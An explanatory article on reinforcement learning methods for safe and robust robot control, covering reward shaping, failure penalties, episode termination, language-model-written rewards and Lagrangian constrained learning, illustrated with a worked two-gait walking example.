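# Reinforcement learning methods that encourage safety and robustness in robot control, and how they are evaluated

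## What safety and robustness mean for a learned robot controller

Reinforcement learning produces a robot controller by trial and error. A program tries commands, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts the controller so that commands that led to high rewards become more likely. Controllers trained this way have enabled four-legged robots to cross rough ground and small drones to beat human champions in races (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*).

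In basic reinforcement learning, damage to the robot, such as from a fall, matters only to the extent that it lowers the reward. A controller that walks well in its training simulator may also slip on a real floor. Researchers have addressed both problems by changing the reward, the training goal, the actions available to the robot, and the simulator. These changes make damage and failure less likely, but very few come with a proof that they prevent either.

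### The learning problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$ (for a walking robot, the joint angles, the speeds, and the position and tilt of the body), a set of actions $A$ (commands to the motors), a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $r$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the robot senses to a command, and in current work it is usually a neural network. One run of the task, say ten seconds of walking, is an episode. The sum of the rewards over an episode is its return. In the formulation that Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, share with most of the field, the goal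 is the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 50 commands a second, a reward two seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A physical robot never observes the full state. It has joint encoders, inertial sensors and perhaps a camera, and it must estimate the rest. Its problem is therefore, strictly, a partially observable MDP. This reduces to an ordinary MDP when the sensors measure the full state without noise, as they can in a simulator.

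Two learning algorithms are standard. Proximal policy optimization (PPO; Schulman et al., 2017) gathers a batch of experience with the current policy, then shifts that policy towards the actions that did better than expected. Its clipped objective discourages large changes in a single update. Soft actor-critic (SAC; Haarnoja et al., 2018) reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy and adds a bonus for random choice of actions so that the robot keeps exploring. Neither algorithm has a term for safety unless the designer writes one into the reward.

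Most of this learning happens in simulators. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) estimates that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would take months of continuous running, wear out parts, break robots and require a person to reset the machine. A modern simulator runs thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, and simulated falls cause no damage. But no simulator matches the robot exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score highly by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that such a policy can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

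### Safety without robustness, and the reverse

For a robot controller, safety means staying within limits on the state (tilt, height, distance from a wall), on the commands (motor torque) or on damage. Gu and colleagues collect several other definitions, including Moldovan and Abbeel's, under which a robot is safe if it can always return to any state it has visited, so none of its mistakes is irreversible. Limits are more practical because an engineer can check a log to see whether the robot stayed within them.

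A robust controller maintains its performance when conditions differ from those in training, such as a wetter floor or a heavier load. Safety and robustness often go together, so they are easy to confuse.

One fallback used on real robots is safe but not robust. When messages between the computer and the robot go missing for too long, the system weakens its commands and brings the robot gradually to a stop, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe as ordinary practice. The robot damages nothing, but a poor network connection is enough to keep it from finishing its task. The fallback makes the robot safe here, rather than the policy, but a policy that had learned to freeze whenever anything looked unfamiliar would behave the same way.

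A controller can be robust without being safe, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk while randomly varying the floor friction, shoves, and errors in its centre of mass and joint sensors. The safety limits required the base of the body to stay at least 0.67 metres up, with no more than 0.35 radians (20 degrees) of sideways roll and 0.5 radians (29 degrees) of pitch. Ordinary PPO ended with about the same reward as a version that took the limits into account, but it broke them in far more episodes. It had learned to keep walking under varied conditions, in postures that the designers had ruled out. Because these results come from training, they show that the reward held up across the randomised conditions, but not how it would hold up outside them. Mestres and colleagues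 also ran whole-body policies trained with their own method on a physical G1, with no further training on the robot.

### Three levels of constraint satisfaction

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey spanning control theory and reinforcement learning, ranks safety claims by strength. It expresses each limit as a function $c$ that is zero or negative while the robot is within the limit. For the humanoid's pitch, $c$ would be the absolute value of the pitch angle minus 0.5.

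The strongest claim is that the robot is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint:

$$c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0 \quad\text{at every time step } k$$

where $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ the command and $w_k$ the random disturbance. A weaker claim attaches a stated probability $p$:

$$\Pr\big(c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0\big)\ge p$$

This probability applies to single time steps, so a high value can still mean that many episodes include a violation. Ten seconds of walking at 50 commands a second is 500 steps. If the steps were independent, a robot that stayed within its limit with probability 99.9% at each step would break it at least once in 39% of such episodes. Mestres and colleagues instead require the robot to stay in the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$.

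At the weakest level the training merely encourages the robot to respect the limit. The designer may tolerate a violation of size $\epsilon$ and charge a penalty that is zero only when $\epsilon$ is zero. Or the designer may bound the expected total over an episode,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\Big]\le d$$

which is the constraint in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). If $c$ is a cost of 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, a budget $d$ of 0.05 permits one fall in twenty episodes on average. It rules out no particular fall.

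Most reinforcement learning methods for robots stay at this weakest level because they start with few assumptions. Brunke and colleagues observe that a guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. A certified safety filter has a known model and a bound on that model's error, and it overrides commands that the model predicts would be unsafe. Reinforcement learning typically starts with neither a model nor an error bound, and in some versions it must also learn the safety limits from examples. It then has to estimate risk by running the policy many times and using neural networks to extend the estimate to situations the runs did not cover.

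Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint violation stays below a bound throughout training. The bound combines the bias in the algorithm's estimates with a sampling error that shrinks as the number of trial episodes grows. The number of episodes the proof requires at each update rises with the number of parameters in the policy, and a neural network has a great many. In their experiments, they ran fewer episodes than the proof requires and did not keep to the step sizes it assumes, so the guarantee is unproved for the policies they trained. They also have no tight figure for the bias. They report that the policies were safer in practice than the loose guarantee would imply. The proof also applies only to the dynamics that generated the training episodes, which in this case were a simulator's and differ from those of a physical humanoid.

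### Harm during training and harm after deployment

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define their subject as learning that maximises expected return where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety during deployment are different problems. A learning program has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, so a robot that learns on its own hardware may break itself long before it has a good policy. A policy trained in simulation can fail there without damaging a robot, so the physical risk begins when it is first run on real hardware.

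García and Fernández divide the field along a similar line. One group of methods changes the optimisation criterion, the quantity that learning maximises. They illustrate the reason for doing so with an example from Heger (1994). One policy has an expected return of 311 and another has 310 (each plus the same small discounted term), but the worst outcome is 44 under the first policy and still 310 under the second. Maximising expected return means choosing the first policy, which returns 1 more on average but can return 266 less. The other group keeps the criterion and changes the exploration process, by giving the program outside knowledge or by steering it away from risky actions. For example, the winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition started its search from neural networks that imitated error-free teachers. García and Fernández acknowledge that the groups overlap, since a new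 criterion also changes which actions the program explores.

Penalties, cost limits and worst-case training change the criterion, while checks on individual actions mostly change how the robot explores. Training over many simulators fits the scheme less well because it changes the world in which the robot learns.

To keep a robot safe while it learns, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require it to satisfy its constraints under every one of a finite set of sampled dynamics models. They derive high-probability guarantees that hold throughout learning, under regularity conditions, and tested the method on a physical robot. Legged robots, however, are still usually trained in simulation and then transferred to hardware, so most of the risk comes after deployment. Learning and deployment overlap when a robot keeps learning in use, and Bao and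 colleagues caution that a policy that keeps changing is hard to verify.

### Where the model is wrong

The nominal model is the engineers' best guess at the simulator values for the robot and its surroundings. Model error is any difference between the dynamics in training and in deployment. Aljalbout et al. and Bao et al. both catalogue its sources, and the following six recur in work on robot control.

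| Source | Usual treatment in a simulator | Behaviour of the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Fixed values, often from design drawings | Payloads and manufacturing differences shift the mass and its centre |
| Friction | A fixed coefficient | Grip changes with wear, moisture, surface texture and sliding speed |
| Motors | The commanded torque, at once | Torque lags, saturates and drops with battery voltage |
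| Delay | None, or a constant | Computing, communication and motor electronics add lag, and messages go missing |
| Sensing | The true state, perhaps with simple random noise | Readings drift, drop out and grow noisier with heat or motion |
| Contact | Rigid bodies, or springs and dampers | Materials deform, and feet stick, slip and lift off |

Errors in a controller's model of a robot's mass and moment of inertia can push the robot past its limits. Brunke and colleagues gave a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, a conventional model-based controller whose model had 150% of the true values. The controller predicted a shallow path at full thrust, but the drone was lighter than the model assumed and quickly crossed the position limit.

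For legged robots, the motors have caused at least as much trouble. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) lists motor dynamics among the dominant sources of modelling error. The clearest evidence comes from *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), in which Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies for a four-legged robot by the same procedure with different motor models. With ideal motors, which respond instantly, the robot could not take a single step without falling. It did no better with an analytical model that included the motor's actual control code and that the team had tuned for more than a week. The team's own method used a neural network that had learned the motors' response from data. Much of the difficulty was delay, which is small enough to overlook. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan and colleagues found a delay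 of about 3 milliseconds in the motor loop of a small quadruped and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds in the computer that ran its walking controller.

Some errors do not come from the physics. *Physical AI* (2026) separates faults in dynamics and sensing from two that are easier to miss. Training may not cover the objects and starting positions that the robot will encounter, and the simulator's test of success may be wrong. For example, the simulator may count a part as inserted because it is at the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. Safety equipment can also add to the error. Aljalbout and colleagues note that engineers often put virtual walls around real robots but leave them out of the simulator, so the policy first encounters them in deployment.

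The usual measure of the damage is the performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the robot, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that this gap can be small even when the simulator is inaccurate, if the policy is robust. However, the gap compares only expected returns, which can hide much about how the policy behaves.

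### Two gaits

Suppose a two-legged robot can walk with either of two gaits, and the floor in the nominal model is dry. The numbers in this example are invented and simple enough to work with by hand.

| Gait | Return | Falls on a dry floor | Falls on a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4% of episodes | 15% of episodes |
| Slow | 7 | 0.5% of episodes | 1% of episodes |

The engineer records a cost of 1 for each fall, separately from the reward. The expected cost per episode is therefore the fall rate, which for the fast gait is 0.04 on the dry floor and 0.15 on the slippery one. The returns are the same on both floors and include no penalty for falling.

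Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the fast gait because its return is 10, compared with 7 for the slow gait, and it would pick the fast gait again on the slippery floor. Measured by return, the fast gait is perfectly robust, with a performance gap of zero. But on the slippery floor, its falls per 1,000 episodes rise from 40 to 150, while the slow gait's rise from 5 to 10.

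## Safety written into the reward: penalties and reward shaping

The most direct way to discourage falls is to reduce the reward when the robot falls. Engineers call this reward shaping, but they use the same name for a technique for speeding up learning, in which extra rewards guide the robot towards good states. In its standard form, that technique does not change which policy is best, so it cannot make the best policy safer. A penalty for falling can make it safer, because it changes which policy scores highest.

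### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The guiding rewards come from a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state. For a walking robot, $\Phi$ might be higher when the body is closer to upright. On each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Leaving discounting aside, the robot gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and the reverse.

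The additions cancel over time. In an episode of $T$ steps, their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each step contributes $+\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so the sum reduces to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as $\Phi$ is bounded. For tasks that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the condition that $\Phi$ must be zero in every final state. In both cases, every policy's return from $s_0$ changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Single steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but no policy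 can use these rewards to raise its return by going round the loop.

Other additions can create such a loop. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem give a small example without discounting, in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward yields 2 and a step back still yields −1. A robot that moves back and forth then gains 1 per round trip and can keep collecting reward without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for steering away. The bicycle drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

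In the two-gait example, both gaits start from the same standing position, so potential-based shaping shifts their returns of 10 and 7 by the same amount, and the fast gait still has the higher return. Giving the fallen state a potential of −100 to get around this would break the rule about final states, and the leftover term, $-100\gamma^T$, would be a penalty for falling.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping rewards with a potential has the same effect as starting the learning program with different estimates of how good each action is. How much the potential speeds up learning therefore depends on how good those initial estimates are. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) cautions that a bad potential can steer exploration away from useful states and slow learning without limit.

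In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, rewarding upright posture, body height and leg symmetry either directly or through potentials. The potentials sped up training only marginally but made it more consistent, with a variance between ten runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards. Because training was unstable with the discount factor inside $F$, they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 in the learning algorithm. The potentials then don't fully cancel, which leaves a direct reward of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, or 1% of the potential, at every step, so the theorem no longer strictly applies.

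### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty subtracts a weight $w$ for each unit of cost, which is one fall in the two-gait example. On the dry floor, the penalised returns are

$$\text{fast: } 10-0.04\,w \qquad\qquad \text{slow: } 7-0.005\,w$$

The slow gait scores higher once $0.035\,w$ exceeds 3, so the weight $w$ must be above $3/0.035$, or about 86. With a weight of 50, the fast gait still scores higher, at 8 to 6.75. With a weight of 100, the slow gait scores 6.5 and the fast gait scores 6.

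The threshold depends on the fall rates in the simulator. On the slippery floor it would be $3/0.14$, or about 21. Training on the dry floor with a weight of 50 would therefore produce the fast gait, even though the slow gait has the higher expected reward on the slippery floor at that weight.

Suppose the engineer would accept a fall in 2% of episodes. The robot could achieve this by using the fast gait in three out of seven episodes, chosen at random, for an average return of about 8.3. No fixed weight singles out that mixture. If $q$ is the share of episodes with the fast gait, the penalised return is

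$$7-0.005\,w+q\,(3-0.035\,w)$$

This is linear in $q$, so the best choice is to use the fast gait every time below the threshold and the slow gait every time above it. Exactly at the threshold, every mixture scores the same, including using the fast gait every time.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, demonstrate the same problem in a two-state example and conclude that penalties are a poor fit for tasks with a budget for failures. They are more favourable to penalties when the robot must never fail. In that case, they prove, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, and earns as much as any safe controller could. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a maximum number of steps, $T_f$, between the moment when failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. Apart from a correction for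 a single step, the penalty that suffices is

$$p^\star\approx\frac{G_{\text{doomed}}-V_{\text{safe}}}{\gamma^{T_f}}$$

Here $G_{\text{doomed}}$ is an upper bound on the reward that a robot can collect once failure is unavoidable. $V_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest return that the best safe controller earns from any state where failure is still avoidable. The denominator accounts for delay, since the penalty arrives only when the robot hits the ground. If the fall takes 25 steps, dividing by $\gamma^{T_f}$ multiplies the required penalty by 1.3 when $\gamma=0.99$ and by 14 when $\gamma=0.9$.

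Other rewards can considerably raise the failure penalty needed for safety. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for reaching a target position and staying there, any positive failure penalty made the best controller safe. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the target position at any speed, the satellite could collect reward on its way to a failure, and the failure penalty had to reach 111. When they instead deducted reward for high speed and thrust, staying safe meant losing a lot of reward, and the required failure penalty rose to 136.

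Massiani and colleagues' result does not cover the two gaits, since the robot sometimes falls with both. Where no controller is always safe, they expect penalties to harm performance. They also leave open whether the result holds for neural networks, where learning about unsafe states can distort the estimates for safe ones. In theory any larger penalty works equally well, but in practice a very large one can lead to poor exploration.

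### Ending the episode as a hidden penalty

Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for training simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, does this and gives the character no reward for the remaining time. Without this rule, the early training data would consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) tests two learning algorithms on simulated locomotion tasks with no reward for staying upright. Both learned to move when a fall ended the episode, but not when the episode continued.

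Ending an episode also penalizes the robot by taking away the reward it could still have earned, and this loss can be larger than the penalty in the reward function. In the humanoid experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the robot could earn up to 15 per step for following speed commands. With a discount factor of 0.99, ending the episode could forfeit about 1,500, compared with an explicit termination penalty of 100.

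Avoiding termination can also lead to bad habits. Without the extra rewards for posture, the same humanoid ran with its legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think it most likely adopted this stance because the added sideways stability helped it avoid termination early in training. It kept the stance, and later its episodes often ended during fast turns.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates the effect of ending the episode in a system where an expert can stop the robot. In the experiment, interventions carried zero reward but still ended the episode. The policy learned to avoid them anyway, and its success at the task collapsed. The remedy was to stop the episode but still count the estimated value of the next state, so that the stop itself carried no penalty.

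With negative rewards, the incentive reverses. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it falls, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If it never falls, its discounted return is −100. If it falls on the first step, its return is −1 minus the penalty for falling. Unless that penalty exceeds 99, the best policy is to fall at once. This can easily happen early in training, when the robot tracks its speed commands badly and incurs most of the other penalties. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps the resulting false optima for a simulated inverted pendulum and shows that a bonus for staying alive can remove them. The reward for a 270-gram quadruped in *Around the World* (2026) includes such a bonus, with a weight of 0.2. A bonus that is too large can encourage a robot to stand still, because it collects the bonus without moving.

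### The reward terms of a walking controller

Rewards for walking controllers usually combine many terms. The reward in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) has 14 for the four-legged ANYmal-D and 16 for the humanoid GR-1. Some terms reward the robot for following speed commands, and most of the others discourage movements that could strain the machine or make it unstable. *FT-WBC* (2026), for example, penalizes large joint torques, rocking of the body and each body part that makes unwanted contact. The following weights come from *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which covers a quadruped, from *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which covers several Unitree robots, and from the humanoid experiment by Jeon and colleagues.

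| Term | What it charges for | Penalty weight | Weight for tracking linear velocity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | Squared joint torques | −0.0002 | 1.5 | *Bridging the Gap*, quadrupeds |
| Smoothness | Change in the command since the last step | −1.5 | 5 | *Isaac Sim-to-Real* |
| Posture | Tilt of the body | −5 | 5 | *Isaac Sim-to-Real* |
| Foot slip | Speed of a foot while it touches the ground | −1 | 5 | *Isaac Sim-to-Real* |
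| Termination | Excessive tilt, self-collision or extreme speed | −100 | 10 | Jeon and colleagues |
| Termination | Early end of the episode | −200 | 1 | *Bridging the Gap*, G1 humanoid |

The weights vary so much partly because the quantities have different units. If each of a quadruped's 12 motors applies 10 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 1,200. With a weight of −0.0002, the penalty is 0.24 per step, compared with a maximum reward of 1.5 for tracking linear velocity.

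A designer can also penalise the robot only when it exceeds a physical limit. The humanoid reward in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises landing forces above 1,100 newtons and foot speeds above 1.5 metres per second just before landing. Such limits are easier to relate to damage than a general penalty on effort, although exceeding them still only lowers the reward.

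Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each posture term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When the direct rewards were large, the humanoid satisfied the posture term at the expense of the rest of the task. Rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Results were far less sensitive to the weights when the same terms were written as potentials. Even at the tuned weights, the direct height reward held the body at an average of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.60-metre target. With the potential, the humanoid settled at 0.639 metres and earned slightly more on the original reward.

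Finding workable weights takes repeated training. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) shows this with a simulated robot that starts with only two rewards, for moving faster than 1 metre per second and for using little torque. The first policy had three faults, and fixing them through rewards alone meant adding terms and adjusting their weights by trial and error. A weight sets only the importance of one term relative to the others, so its effect is hard to predict before training. Some faults show up late, and the *Attention-Based Map Encoding* controllers needed a second stage of training, with a penalty for moving the joints while standing, to transfer better to the physical robots.

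### Rewards written by language models

Language models can do some of this work. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this on physical robots, using GPT-4. It builds on Eureka, in which a language model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains a policy with each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. Eureka's search tends to favour rewards without safety terms, because a policy can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors. *DrEureka* therefore adds safety instructions to the prompt. For a Unitree Go1 quadruped, the instructions were to keep the torso level and about 0.34 metres high, move the legs smoothly and keep the joints within their limits.

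The final reward GPT-4 wrote for the Go1 robot multiplies five factors, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, instead of adding weighted penalties. If any joint passes its limit, the joint-limit factor is zero and the robot gets no reward for that step, even if it runs well. The product is never negative, so the robot has no incentive to end the episode early.

GPT-4 also set the ranges for domain randomization, which trains a policy in many simulators with randomly varied physical parameters. Ma and colleagues then ran the policies on a 5-metre track with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

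| Reward | Randomization ranges | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instructions | None | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4 (mean of 16 sets) | 1.66 | 4.64 |

Without randomization, the policy trained with safety instructions walked, but the one trained without them did not. This is the experiment's closest test of the instructions on a real robot, though it compares only one reward function of each type. With human-designed randomization ranges, the policy trained with the GPT-4 reward was barely faster than the one trained with the human reward, so most of DrEureka's speed advantage came from its randomization ranges. The human-designed policy had also learned to run at various speeds, not only at 2 metres per second.

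Speed and distance measure safety indirectly, and other results from the same work are less encouraging. In two variants, Ma and colleagues kept the DrEureka reward but gave GPT-4 little or no guidance on plausible ranges. In each variant, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as it could. DrEureka's policies rotated it further on average than the human-designed policy (4.67 radians compared with 3.24), but they held it for only 16.3 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy never dropped it.

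Later methods change how the search works or where the reward comes from. Among the successors that *ROOT* (2026) cites, ORSO selects rewards while policies are training, and RF-Agent organises the search as a tree. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to generate rewards during learning. In its examples on physical robots, the new rewards corrected failures of an existing policy, but these examples are qualitative and concern task success rather than damage. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* turns a language model's feedback into a potential. By the 1999 theorem, this shaping could not make the optimal policy safer even if the model identified every dangerous state. The paper's pilot experiment ran without the shaping, so it provides no evidence of faster learning either.

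### Why engineers use penalties

Penalties work with any algorithm that maximises reward. The engineer adds a penalty term to the reward function and trains as before. Jeon and colleagues trained with PPO, and *Bridging the Gap* applies its penalties with SAC. Neither algorithm needs a separate estimate of cost or a check on each command while the robot runs. Policies trained this way also run on hardware. In the *Isaac Sim-to-Real* experiments, a physical quadruped followed speed commands and responded to pushes.

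A simple penalty can also compete with specialised methods. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with safety constraints, in which penalty methods found useful policies that met the constraints. The penalty methods outperformed constrained algorithms, including the widely used constrained policy optimization.

The engineer still has to find the weight, usually by training a policy, counting its falls, changing the weight and training again. Each attempt takes a full training run, and in the two-gait example no weight would produce a fall rate between 0.5% and 4%. Lagrangian methods automate the search by adjusting the weight during training until the policy meets a set safety limit.

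## Limits on expected cost: constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning starts from a budget instead of a weight. The engineer states how much cost is acceptable, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return within that budget. Formally, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a cost function $c$ and a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]\le d$$

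A robot can have several costs, such as falls, collisions and excessive torque, each with its own budget. A policy that stays within every budget is called feasible.

The theory usually discounts cost the same way as reward, which works poorly for safety. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 50 commands a second, a fall ten seconds into an episode counts for less than 1% of a fall at the start. Experiments therefore often use the undiscounted total cost per episode.

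In the two-gait example, with a dry floor and a budget of 0.02 (one fall in 50 episodes), the best policy uses the fast gait in 3/7 of episodes and has a return of about 8.29. No fixed penalty could make this mixture the only optimal policy.

### Turning the budget into a weight

The standard approach combines the return and the budget in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

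The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ works as a penalty weight. For each policy, take the minimum of $L$ over $\lambda$. If the policy is over budget, raising $\lambda$ without limit drives $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, $\lambda=0$ minimizes $L$, which leaves the plain return. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the best feasible policy.

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. One training cycle runs as follows:

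1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate $C(\pi)$.
3. Change the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+K\,(C(\pi)-d)\big)$, where $K$ is a step size.
4. Update the policy to earn more of the reward $r-\lambda c$.

The method is called PPO-Lagrangian when the last step uses PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian instead uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy.

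Suppose the multiplier starts at 80, the step size is 500, and the algorithm always finds the best gait for the current multiplier. The fast gait is 0.02 over budget, so each update with it adds 10 to the multiplier. The slow gait is 0.015 under budget, so each update with it subtracts 7.5.

| Multiplier | Best gait | Falls | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Fast | 4% | +10 |
| 90 | Slow | 0.5% | −7.5 |
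| 82.5 | Fast | 4% | +10 |
| 92.5 | Slow | 0.5% | −7.5 |
| 85 | Fast | 4% | +10 |
| 95 | Slow | 0.5% | −7.5 |
| 87.5 | Slow | 0.5% | −7.5 |

The multiplier is then back at 80 and the sequence repeats. The fast gait appears in three of the seven rows, so the average fall rate is exactly 2% and the average return is 8.29, but no single row has those values. An engineer who stops training and keeps the last policy gets either twice the permitted fall rate or a return of only 7. To get the best mixture, the engineer would have to save all seven policies and pick one at random for each episode. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) presents a method meant to make the final policy itself converge.

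### When the weight and the budget agree

Training looks for the multiplier $\lambda$ that gives the lowest maximum of $L$ over policies. In the original problem, the policy is chosen first, and then the multiplier is chosen to minimize $L$. Swapping the order can change the answer. For any $\lambda$, the maximum of $L$ is at least the best feasible return. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these upper bounds and the best feasible return.

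For the two gaits, $L$ is $10-0.02\,\lambda$ with the fast gait and $7+0.015\,\lambda$ with the slow one. The higher of the two lines is lowest where they cross, at $\lambda=3/0.035$, or about 86. This is the weight at which a fixed penalty scores both gaits equally. $L$ is 8.29 there, the same as the return of the best mixture, so the gap is zero when the robot can choose between gaits at random. If it had to use one gait in every episode, only the slow gait would be feasible. The best return would then be 7 and the bound would still be 8.29, leaving a gap of 1.29.

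Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general under three conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, at least one policy must meet every budget with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the policy must be free to choose any probability distribution over actions in each state.

The result is not obvious, because return is a non-convex function of the policy. The proof uses the frequencies with which the robot visits each state and takes each action there. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy that produces it, just as mixing gaits gives every fall rate between 0.5% and 4%. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition makes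 the gap zero.

A gap can reappear because a neural network can represent only some policies. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within an error $\epsilon$, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by an amount proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and to the size of the rewards and multipliers. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step and a multiplier of 86, an error of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 8.7, when the maximum possible return is 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use don't meet this assumption, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single distribution, and so may be unable to choose at random between two distinct gaits.

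In a test of the theory, a program had to reach a goal on a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when training found the best policy for every multiplier, and shrank more slowly when training took a single learning step each time. With very coarse policies, the program could not learn the task and the gap stayed large.

The theorem also assumes one fixed set of dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the duality gap is above zero when the policy must meet its budget under uncertain dynamics.

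### Why cost swings around the budget

In practice, an algorithm alternates between small updates to the policy and the multiplier rather than finding the best policy for each multiplier, so the cost responds late. The multiplier keeps growing while the cost is over budget and peaks only when the cost has come back down to the budget. The penalty is therefore heaviest when no correction is needed, and it pushes the cost well below the budget. The multiplier then shrinks, the robot returns to riskier ways of earning reward, and the cost climbs again.

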